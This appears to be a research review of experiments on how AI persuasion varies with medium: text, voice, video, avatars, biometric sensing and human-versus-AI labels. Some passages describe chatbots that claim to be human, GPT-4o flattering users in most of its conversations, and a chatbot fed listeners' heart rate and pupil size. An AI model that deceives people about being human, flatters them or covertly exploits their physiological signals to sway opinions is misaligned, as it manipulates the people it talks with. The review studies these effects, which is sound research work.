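This second forecast is less reliable than the first. It extends the curve well below 12 claims, where there is no data from the two AI versions. It also assumes that debaters could recall three times as many relevant facts while talking. They typed about 34 words a minute, close to an ordinary typing speed, so typing was probably a large part of what limited them. But they must have spent some of their 95 seconds reading and thinking, and speech would not shorten that. Still, they could catch up by doubling their claims rather than tripling them, since doubling would add about 2.6 points, enough for a tie when combined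 with the AI's loss.

Based on these numbers, moving from text to speech could reduce AI's lead over skilled people far more than it reduces AI's persuasive effect. Experiments in which people speak with an AI can replace the assumed word counts with measured ones.

### Other limits of the typed contest

The chat software slowed the human persuaders in ways that ordinary messaging doesn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. They acknowledge that people might do better where they can paste prepared answers. A campaign worker with a file of well-researched paragraphs could send one almost as fast as an AI. AI's lead might therefore be smaller in text chats that allow pasting, although choosing the right paragraph would still take time.

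The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, as the researchers acknowledge. A friend or a family doctor may need very few facts to change someone's mind, and these experiments don't show how many an AI would need to compete with someone the listener already knows.

Speech differs from text in more than speed. The researchers acknowledge that rapport and social standing might matter more in spoken conversation, but they cite studies that found little benefit from video or attentive listening. The results from the constrained AI don't settle the question, because they only show what happens when an AI types like a person. Nobody in the experiment spoke, so the debaters couldn't use their voices or faces to persuade.

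## Is a spoken AI more persuasive than a typed one?

A spoken AI could change people's opinions and still be less persuasive than the same AI in text. Several experiments bear on whether a spoken AI persuades at all, which can be shown by comparing its listeners with people it didn't try to persuade. The best of these experiments indicate that it does. Showing that speech makes an AI more persuasive requires randomly assigning people to hear it or read it. The few experiments that address this question are small and mostly concern shopping.

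### Can a spoken AI change opinions?

The clearest evidence comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 616 UK adults to rate whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and could interrupt it. The AI had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another. In the third, it had no assigned position. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

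Frantzi and colleagues did not tell the AI to persuade anyone. They told it to keep the conversation going, keep its replies short and, in two of the groups, hold its position if it could. Most typed experiments tell the model to be as persuasive as possible, but they wanted something closer to an everyday conversation with an AI that has a view.

In the table, a negative number means movement towards "not far enough". The margins of error follow from the standard errors in the study.

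| The AI's assigned position | Shift compared with the control group | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −1.27 to −0.65 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | +0.14 to +0.62 |
| None | −0.37 | −0.64 to −0.10 |

The control group makes it unlikely that people moved just because they spent a few minutes thinking aloud about feminism. But nobody in that group had a conversation, and talking to any attentive listener might change how people answer. Comparing the two groups whose AI took opposite sides avoids this problem, because both had a conversation with the same model. They ended 1.34 points apart, which would be 13.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This gap includes movement in both directions.

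When the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people who disagreed moved further towards its view than people who already agreed. Each extra point towards "too far" at the start added about a quarter of a point to the shift, so someone who began at 8 would have moved about one point more than someone who began at 4. This may be partly because people already near 0 had little room to move.

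The AI shifted opinion more than twice as far when it argued for "not far enough" as when it argued for "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o leans towards the feminist position and argues better for views it leans towards. The transcripts fit that explanation. The AI introduced evidence in 98 percent of conversations when defending "not far enough" and in 88 percent when defending "too far". It engaged with participants' reasons 82.7 percent of the time when they opposed "not far enough", but only 24.5 percent of the time when they opposed "too far". The researchers add that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far".

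However, the size of this asymmetry depends on the comparison group. An AI with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Compared with that group, telling the AI to defend that view moved opinion a further 0.59 points, and telling it to defend the opposite view moved opinion 0.75 points in the other direction. Much of the asymmetry could therefore come from an effect common to all the conversations, which added to the effect of one instruction and partly offset the effect of the other.

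People were poor judges of how much the AI had changed their opinions. They rated it about equally persuasive whichever position it took. They also rated it 1.70 points more persuasive, on a 0-to-10 scale, when it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them or softened its disagreement until it no longer challenged them. Sycophancy had no detectable association with actual opinion change. That last result is uncertain because roughly 90 percent of the conversations were sycophantic, which left few for comparison. The margin of error allows an effect of about half a point in either direction.

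The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. About 29 percent of people who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample, often because of technical problems with the voice software. Dropout didn't differ significantly between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the shifts in opinion.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence from a newer model, GPT-5. Participants rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message, so the researchers could see when opinions moved. Most participants typed, but 24 spoke to the AI and heard it reply. Their opinions moved further in the direction the AI argued than those of a control group that discussed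 an unrelated subject, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). They also had a transcript on the screen throughout, so they may have been persuaded partly by reading.

### Does the kind of voice matter?

Researchers at Brigham Young University ran a much larger experiment by telephone. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports that 4,300 people talked with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. Every agent had the same prompt and a randomly assigned male or female voice.

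In research on human persuaders, it is hard to tell whether listeners are reacting to the voice or the argument, because men and women tend to differ in both how they sound and how they argue. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that researchers can change an AI's voice while keeping its rhetorical strategy the same. The control isn't perfect, since people may talk differently to a female voice and so prompt different replies from the AI.

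The experiment detected no overall difference in persuasiveness between male and female voices. But female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. An AI that can choose its voice could avoid this disadvantage by matching the voice to the argument, which a human canvasser can't do.

Because the experiment compares two voices, it can't show whether either one was more persuasive than text.

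### Does AI keep its lead over people when both speak?

The *GPT-4o System Card* describes a 2024 test of spoken persuasion that OpenAI ran while assessing the model's risks. More than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race either listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences immediately and a week later.

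| Format and speaker | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

In the voice test, GPT-4o's conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human ones, and its clips had 78 percent. GPT-4o had no clear lead over people in text either. In OpenAI's own text tests, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, and they did better in only three of twelve comparisons. The AI models that beat professional canvassers in typed contests came out much later. GPT-4o's weaker result in speech fits the idea that typing puts people at a disadvantage, but it could also reflect the older model. The test shows that a 2024 model was less persuasive than people in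 speech, but not whether a current one would be.

In OpenAI's experiment, talking with GPT-4o was no more persuasive than listening to a clip of it, whereas in typed experiments a chat with the same model was considerably more persuasive than a static message. Nearly all of the spoken effect had disappeared after a week, while more than a third of the typed effect in the first study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues remained after a month. These results don't establish that speech caused either difference, because party preference may be harder to shift for long than an opinion on a single policy, and OpenAI's clips may have contained as much information as its conversations.

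### Why comparing separate studies doesn't work

Converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the largest shift that Frantzi and colleagues found is 9.6 points, close to the average of 9.4 in the typed experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that speech and text are about equally persuasive. The spoken AI had no instruction to persuade, which probably made its effect smaller. The control group in that study had no conversation, which might have made the effect look larger. The spoken study also used a single issue, on which GPT-4o seems to have a leaning, while the typed experiments averaged over hundreds.

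That last difference could be enough to hide any effect of the voice. When the spoken AI changed sides, its effect fell from 9.6 points to 3.8. Speech would seem either as persuasive as text or less than half as persuasive, depending on which figure was used.

OpenAI's risk ratings for GPT-4o are also weak evidence about whether text or voice is more persuasive, because the two ratings come from different tests. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium" in text and "low" in voice. The text tests measured opinions on political topics and compared GPT-4o with professionally written articles, while the voice tests measured party preference and compared it with human speakers.

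Moore and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison within one study because they used the same AI for typed and spoken conversations. However, they recruited the 24 people who spoke and the 32 in the standard text condition separately, so any difference could come from who took part. The groups would also be far too small to reveal a modest difference even if people had been randomly assigned.

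A rule of thumb shows how large a proper test would have to be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

people, where d is the difference and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary after the adjustment for where they began. Suppose that s is 20 points. If speech and text differed by 2 points, about as much as the earlier rough estimate of what an AI loses by speaking slowly, each group would need 16 × (20 / 2)² = 1,600 people. With groups of 24 and 32, the difference would have to be about 15 points, which is larger than the whole effect of most typed conversations.

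### Experiments that assign people to speech or text

Frantzi and colleagues describe evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse. They cite *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a synthetic voice whose prosody (stress, pitch and rhythm) was adjusted to take account of what the listener already knew. A human salesperson does something similar by stressing the new part of a sentence, as in "this one also works *underwater*".

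People who heard the adjusted voice had a better opinion of the camera's brand than people who read the text. They also found the agent more human-like and its advice better suited to them, and a statistical analysis suggested that these two impressions explained the voice's advantage. Voorveld and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech may have to reach a certain quality before listeners treat it as human-like. If so, older experiments with flat voices would understate how persuasive current voices can be.

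This is direct evidence that speech can be more persuasive than text, but most people have no settled view of a camera brand to defend, so the result may not hold for topics on which they do. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which is 10 points if the standard deviation is 20. Small experiments that find a difference also tend to exaggerate it, because a smaller difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

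An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a scenario in which a virtual assistant recommended something through a smart speaker, by voice on a smartphone, or as text on a phone's screen, and the text was the most persuasive. People who heard the smart speaker were also the most worried about security, so some of them may have been reacting to an internet-connected microphone in the home rather than to speech itself. The participants also didn't have a real conversation, in which a voice might have built rapport.

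The two results can both be right. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), which also compares voice and text assistants, proposes that differences between them come from human-likeness and mental effort. A voice may seem more human than text but be harder to follow. Speech would then persuade better than text when the voice is good and the recommendation is simple, but worse when the voice is poor or the argument is complicated. The most persuasive typed AIs make dozens of factual claims in one conversation, so mental effort might matter most in political persuasion. No experiment covered here tests that prediction with political arguments.

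Researchers can randomly assign people to speech or text even for several weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT using text, a neutral AI voice or an expressive AI voice for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study measured whom people would turn to about personal matters, not whether they changed an opinion. The same design would test persuasion if participants rated their agreement with a political statement at the beginning and end.

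Such a test would also need to separate the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of its speed. Two experiments by Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, with 343 and 594 participants, offer a model. They studied how devices ask permission to use people's data, and varied both the speaking rate and whether the request came as text or voice. If speech persuaded people less than text when both were given equal time, but more when both used the same number of words, the voice itself would be increasing persuasion and its slowness would be reducing it.

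### What human voices add

Research on human speakers gives a reason to expect speech to be more persuasive. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) predicted that people would judge someone whose opinion they reject as more mentally capable, and more human, if they heard that person explain the belief than if they read the same content. Three experiments on polarising issues supported this.

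The Washington Post's *Science shows why it's important to speak — not write* describes an experiment in which about 300 people watched, heard or read arguments about war, abortion or music. Listeners judged the speakers about as favourably as viewers did, so the voice seems to have been enough without a face. The results were less consistent when people already agreed with the speaker. A further experiment suggested that intonation and pauses were part of the explanation, and a synthetic voice can imitate both.

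These experiments mainly measured what people thought of the speaker. Someone can decide that an opponent is thoughtful and still disagree just as strongly. The Washington Post summarised the research as showing that a voice is more persuasive than writing, but the evidence for that is slim. The Association for Psychological Science describes preliminary data from one experiment, in which people found spoken messages more persuasive than written ones, including word-for-word transcripts of the speech. Because the transcripts used the same words, better wording can't explain that difference. But people can find a message persuasive without being persuaded, and in the conversations that Frantzi and colleagues studied, perceived persuasiveness did not match actual persuasion.

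The benefit of voice may also be smaller for an AI than for a person. *AI vs. Human Voices* tested corrections of myths about COVID-19 vaccines on 228 people, using either a human or an AI voice. Listeners found the human more credible, and the human voice influenced their attitudes more, particularly when the message was a story. They might have disliked the sound of the AI voice or distrusted a machine as a source, and a better voice would fix only the first problem. The experiment didn't include a text version, so the AI voice could still have been more persuasive than text.

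### Recorded and conversational campaign calls

Political campaigns have used automated voices for years. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes one of the largest tests in *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* Daron Shaw, Donald Green and two colleagues published the experiment in 2012, using a sample of 463,529 Republican voters from the Texas Republican primary of March 2006. Governor Rick Perry, who was very popular with the party's voters, recorded a message supporting Don Willett for the state Supreme Court.

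The researchers randomised the calls in two ways. In 1,597 precincts, they chose half at random and had the campaign call every targeted household in that half. In the remaining precincts, they chose half of 170,927 households at random to be called. Official voting records showed how many people voted and, by precinct, how many voted for Willett. These records are a stronger measure than survey answers, and they include people who hung up.

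The call reached 85 percent of its targets, but 54 percent got it on an answering machine and only 31 percent picked up. It had no significant effect on turnout or on Willett's margin. The estimates leaned in his favour, so a small effect is possible, and at about five cents a call even that might have been worth the money. Kling and Stratmann (2022) later found, in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, that automated calls increased voting in a large field experiment, in contrast to most published research. However, getting supporters to vote is a different task from changing anyone's mind.

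The Texas result shows that a familiar, trusted voice doesn't guarantee persuasion, but it is weak evidence about conversational AI because a recording can't answer questions or respond to objections. The recording also arrived the day before the vote, and most of the people it reached got it only as an answering machine message.

Tong and Coster (2023), in *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller*, reported that Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania Democrat running for Republican Scott Perry's congressional seat in 2024, had begun using an AI phone volunteer called Ashley. It could hold a conversation, and none of its answers were prerecorded. According to PoliticsPA, Ashley introduced itself as an artificial intelligence and answered questions about both candidates in a slightly metallic voice, which its makers chose to remind people that they were talking to a machine.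 If sounding human makes a voice persuasive, that choice may have reduced Ashley's influence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley, a campaign's AI caller, had made thousands of calls by mid-December 2023. This shows that a campaign could already use a talking AI to reach voters, with weaker models than those available now. To find out whether the calls won any votes, the campaign would have had to leave a random group of voters uncalled and compare the two groups afterwards.

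## Does a visible face or video add persuasion?

Recorded video persuades slightly better than text. It is much less clear whether a face makes a talking AI any more persuasive, because the main experiment that gave an AI a face also gave it a voice.

### Recorded video

The best evidence on recorded video comes from Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. Their two experiments, with 7,609 Americans, distinguished believing a video from being persuaded by it. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the typed AI experiments, explains the difference in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* with an advertisement for stain remover. Someone can believe that the stain really came out of the shirt and still not want to buy the product.

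One experiment used 48 professionally made political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each participant went through three or four messages, and for each one a computer randomly chose whether they watched the clip, read a transcript or saw nothing. The transcript repeated every word of the audio and described the important images, so that text and video carried the same information. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, participants rated how sure they were that Sanders had really said public college should be free, and how much they agreed that it should be.

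The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Attitude, video against text | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Attitude, text against no message | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Video made people more confident than text did that an event had happened, but its advantage in changing attitudes was only about a third as large. The largest advantage in attitudes among the 72 clips was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. The researchers found no consistent differences in video's advantage by age, party or political knowledge, which counts against the idea that video works mainly on people who know little about politics.

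If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, video would add two or three points. Reading the transcript had a similarly small effect, so watching a clip moved attitudes about twice as far as reading it. For AI, it matters whether video adds a fixed two or three points or doubles the effect of the words. If a typed chat moves opinion by 9 points, the same conversation on video would move it by 11 or 12 points in the first case and 18 in the second. The COVID-19 transcripts had twice the effect of the advertising transcripts, yet the gain from video was only slightly larger, which points towards a fixed gain. But the margins of error are wide, and none of the transcripts came close to the effect of a long chat.

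The comparison may overstate video's advantage over text. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that an article written for readers would probably persuade better than a transcript that describes camera shots. They also kept only people who could show that they had watched and heard a test clip. In the advertising experiment, about four in ten of those who agreed to take part failed the technical checks or dropped out before passing them.

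Outside a survey, however, someone scrolling through a feed might be more likely to look at a video than at text, Rand told MIT News. Video would then reach more people without being any more persuasive to those who watch.

Video's advantage in belief could also matter more for fabricated footage. The study's clips were all genuine, and most people had little reason to doubt that a senator had made a speech. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe can do damage only if viewers think the event happened. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test fakes, and they say that future research should.

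*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting material in a survey about foreign policy: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone, and a short text. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. The researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences. The video and both long texts outperformed the short text on everything except attentiveness.

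In that experiment, a more detailed account mattered more than video. This fits the evidence from typed chats, in which AI was more persuasive when it supplied more material. But surveys of this kind usually describe a situation and ask what the government should do. A speaker arguing a case might gain more from appearing on screen.

### A chatbot against a campaign advertisement

A text chatbot can persuade people more than a campaign video does, but this result is only weak evidence on how text and video compare as media. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, some participants considered whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They chatted with an AI that argued in favour, watched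 a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the same case, or watched an unrelated video.

The chat raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

Chen and colleagues planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier experiment, reweighted to match their own participants. The AI's effect was 13.6 percentage points, while the advertisement's was 5.9 after reweighting and 9.7 before, so the size of the AI's lead on this issue depends heavily on the reweighting. The second experiment had no advertisement group.

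The chat and the video differed in much more than their medium. The chatbot wrote a median of 614 words, while the video's length leaves room for perhaps 75 to 150 at an ordinary speaking pace. The chatbot could also answer objections, and it held people's attention for longer. To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers would have to put the chatbot's side of the conversation on video or turn the advertisement into text. The comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for, provided voters would complete a seven-turn chat.

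Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation that typed AI persuades by supplying information. They gave half of their chatbots the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which was to supply information. Overall, these chatbots were no more persuasive than the others. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 percentage points with it and 20.4 without it. When another AI rated 4,790 of the conversations, the use of explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with how far people moved.

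This weakens the case that every lost claim reduces persuasion. If newer models rely less on the number of facts they present, speaking aloud, on or off camera, would also reduce their persuasiveness less than the earlier rough calculation suggests. Facts may still matter, though, because a capable model may offer plenty of them without being told to, and the ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the model made.

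### Talking avatars

Unlike a recorded video, an AI avatar can respond. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. People in four groups talked aloud with an AI that had a picture and a synthetic voice. It appeared as a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman, depending on the group. A fifth group typed to a chatbot without a face or voice, and the sixth had no conversation.

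Before and after the intervention, everyone chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, soap and shampoo. One product in each pair had less packaging. People in the conversation groups spent at least five minutes discussing sustainability with the AI. The table compares each avatar with the text chatbot, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Avatar | Extra low-packaging choices, out of 4 | Difference in environmental attitudes, on a 1 to 7 scale |
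|---|---|---|
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.67) | 0.11 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Emma Watson | 0.50 (0.22 to 0.80) | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.89) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.59) |

The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because both had a neutral personality, parallel instructions and the same facts. Her advantage of 0.40 choices is equivalent to two people in five changing one product, but she had no detectable advantage in changing general environmental attitudes. None of the AIs, with or without a face, made people detectably more willing to donate or share climate information than people who had no conversation, and none increased support for climate policy.

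Nobody in the experiment bought or received a product. Participants had just talked about packaging, so they could easily guess which option the researchers hoped they would choose. Those who had said aloud that they would cut down on plastic may also have felt more obliged to choose accordingly.

The text chatbot did no better than no conversation. The difference was 0.002 choices, with a margin of error of about ±0.28. Scores rose by roughly 0.6 in both groups, perhaps because people had become familiar with the task. The political experiments did show that text can persuade.

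The failure may be due to the instructions, which let each AI bring up one comparison between refills and other packaging and otherwise give figures only when someone asked. The most persuasive text-only AIs offer dozens of facts without being asked. So the experiment shows that a spoken AI with a picture beat a weak text-only AI, but it might not beat a strong one.

The study also can't show that the face helped. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that the picture, the voice and the switch from typing to speaking were all introduced together. Their system used only static images, so the avatar appears to have been a still picture with a live voice. The voice alone could account for the whole advantage. A group that heard the unnamed woman without seeing her would have helped to separate the effect of the face from that of the voice.

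People didn't find the avatar more credible, either. The unnamed woman and the chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7 for credibility. An avatar may increase social presence, the feeling of being with another mind rather than using a tool, without changing what people do. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an earlier experiment in which an embodied agent felt more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

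The whale changed attitudes by 0.31 points more than the unnamed woman did. Both had a picture and a voice, so the presence of these can't explain the difference. The whale also had a different script, in which it described in the first person what was happening to its home. That story may have affected attitudes more than the whale's appearance did.

About half of the participants returned two months later. By then, only the beluga group still chose more low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation (0.66 more out of 4). The researchers couldn't establish that the beluga's effect lasted longer than those of the other avatars. Some people had talked with their assigned AI again in the meantime, so the result doesn't measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

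### Does a moving face add anything to a voice?

One small experiment varied voice and animation separately. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, had 92 people talk with an AI version of themselves thirty years older. It replied in text, in a copy of the participant's own voice, or as an animated portrait speaking in that voice. A control group talked to an AI that had a neutral voice and didn't play their future self.

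All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did. The gain was 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the animated portrait and 0.60 for text, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. People also rated the three versions about equally persuasive.

With 23 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the formats are equivalent. By the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, groups that small would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, around eight times video's advantage over text in changing attitudes. The text and voice groups also saw a still portrait of their aged face, so the experiment mainly tests whether making the portrait talk and move helps. Feeling close to one's future self is also quite different from giving up a political opinion.

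The format did seem to change what people talked about. Careers and business made up 53 percent of the messages in text conversations. Reflections on life and the future were more common with the voice (26 percent) and the animated portrait (31 percent) than in text (19 percent). A face or voice could therefore affect persuasion indirectly, by shifting the conversation to subjects on which people are easier or harder to persuade.

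A proper test of whether a visible face adds persuasion would keep the same talking AI and change only what people see. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, built software that makes this possible. It captures the sound of an ordinary voice service, such as ChatGPT's, and uses it to animate an avatar. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one, or one whose mouth moves with the speech. Hamada and Gu have not yet measured whether the avatar makes a difference.

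Their design would measure the total effect of the avatar, including any effect of people talking differently to a face and so getting different replies. To measure the effect of the face alone, Hamada and Gu suggest playing the same recorded speech to everyone, though participants then couldn't have a conversation.

If a face added 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as video added to text, a test would need 16 × (1 / 0.1)² = 1,600 people per group to detect it. The avatar experiments described here had at most 100 people per group, so they could easily miss an advantage that would matter to a campaign reaching millions.

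### Reading the listener's body

An AI on a video call could also watch the person it is talking to. In an early test of how much that might help, Wei and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment in which a chatbot received its listener's heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations.

Each of the 24 participants had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. The researchers told them about the sensing halfway through. Before that, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the readings. Participants moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings, compared with 12 of 46 without them.

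On a 0 to 100 scale, 0.57 points would be 9.5, as much as the whole effect of a typical typed chat. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 points. An experiment this small can suggest that the effect isn't zero, but it can't show whether the effect is trivial or enormous. Each person talked to the chatbot both with and without the readings, which is an advantage over comparing two separate groups of 12. But each conversation covered a different topic, which adds noise, and the participants all came through university channels.

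It is also uncertain whether the chatbot understood anyone's feelings. When it was given the readings and told to use them, it asked fewer questions and made more plain statements. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent otherwise. If that style caused the extra persuasion, a developer could get the same benefit by telling the chatbot to write that way, without a headset.

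In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had judges look for signs that the chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. The judges found such signs in nearly every reply when the chatbot had both the readings and the instruction, in 15 percent when it had only the instruction, and in 3 percent when it had only the readings. So the readings did change what the chatbot wrote, but false readings might have changed it just as much.

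After the researchers revealed the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study this size. They found no clear evidence that the chatbot's effect on opinions fell similarly. People may have become more suspicious without becoming harder to persuade. But the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

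### Persuading in person

People can see and hear door-to-door canvassers in person, and some of these conversations have lasting effects. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment in which conversations of about ten minutes on Florida doorsteps reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. According to Inverse's *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*, an unsound earlier canvassing study had made them wonder whether they could design a real experiment on the question.

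*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three later field experiments by the same researchers. In these, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In one experiment, canvassers who only made arguments had no detectable effect. Those who made the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months.

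The stories therefore made the difference, since a real person at the door was not enough to make the arguments work. Stories can also be told through other channels. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested different kinds of storytelling separately and found support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group. A chatbot can retell such experiences in text or aloud, although it has none of its own.

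These experiments don't show how much physical presence adds, because nobody held the same conversations by text for comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a typed version of the method, deep canvassing, in their chats, and it did worse than a basic instruction to persuade. Deep canvassing may need a person with a real story to tell. It may also work better on deep-seated prejudice than on the policy questions in those chats, or need more time than a typed conversation allowed.

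A visibly present person might also persuade better than a chatbot by listening attentively, which could make people less defensive, encourage them to think about the message and improve their opinion of the persuader. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested this in video conversations in *Listen for a change?* and found that skilled listening did not increase persuasion. An AI may therefore gain little persuasive power from nodding at the right moments. But people could see the persuader whether or not the persuader listened well, so the experiment didn't test the effect of seeing a face.

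## Does it matter whether people think the speaker is human?

Many experiments on AI persuasion tell participants that they are talking to an AI. If people discount what a machine tells them, those experiments understate how persuasive an AI posing as a person could be. Researchers can test this by changing only who people think the message comes from. In most such tests, this has made little or no detectable difference, though one experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories found a large one. Telling people what an AI's instructions are seems to matter more than telling them that it is an AI.

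### One message, three labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025, later published in *PNAS Nexus*), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write a persuasive message for each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which the survey attributed at random to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody.

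Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger, so there may be no difference. The rises with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. The experiment had no control group, but that doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

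About nine in ten people in the two labelled groups believed the label. When the researchers left out those who didn't, the human label's advantage grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). This analysis is less reliable, because more people doubted the human label than the AI one, and removing them may have left a more trusting group among those given the human label. Even the top of the confidence interval for this estimate, 3.74 points, is well under half the average shift.

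The choice of messages may have kept the difference small. Gallegos and colleagues picked subjects on which few people have firm views, and they told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement. Readers can weigh that kind of argument without caring much who wrote it. The researchers expect an AI label to weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more.

Some older research seems to show a larger penalty for messages labeled as AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments significantly less persuasive when the label said they came from an AI rather than a human. But the experiment measured only these ratings, not whether people changed their opinions.

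### Chatbots that pose as people

A conversation gives an AI more chances to seem human, but also to reveal that it isn't. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to four groups. Two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state college tuition. It identified itself as a human to one group and as an AI to the other. A third group watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, and the fourth watched an unrelated video.

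Averaged across three questions on a 1 to 5 scale, the chatbots raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Claiming to be human changed the effect by 0.00 points immediately and 0.02 after five weeks. The margin of error on the immediate result is about 0.065 points, so the claim could have raised or lowered the chatbots' effect, but by less than a fifth.

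This is good evidence that an AI gains little by claiming to be human, but weaker evidence about what happens when people believe the claim, because it may not fool anyone.

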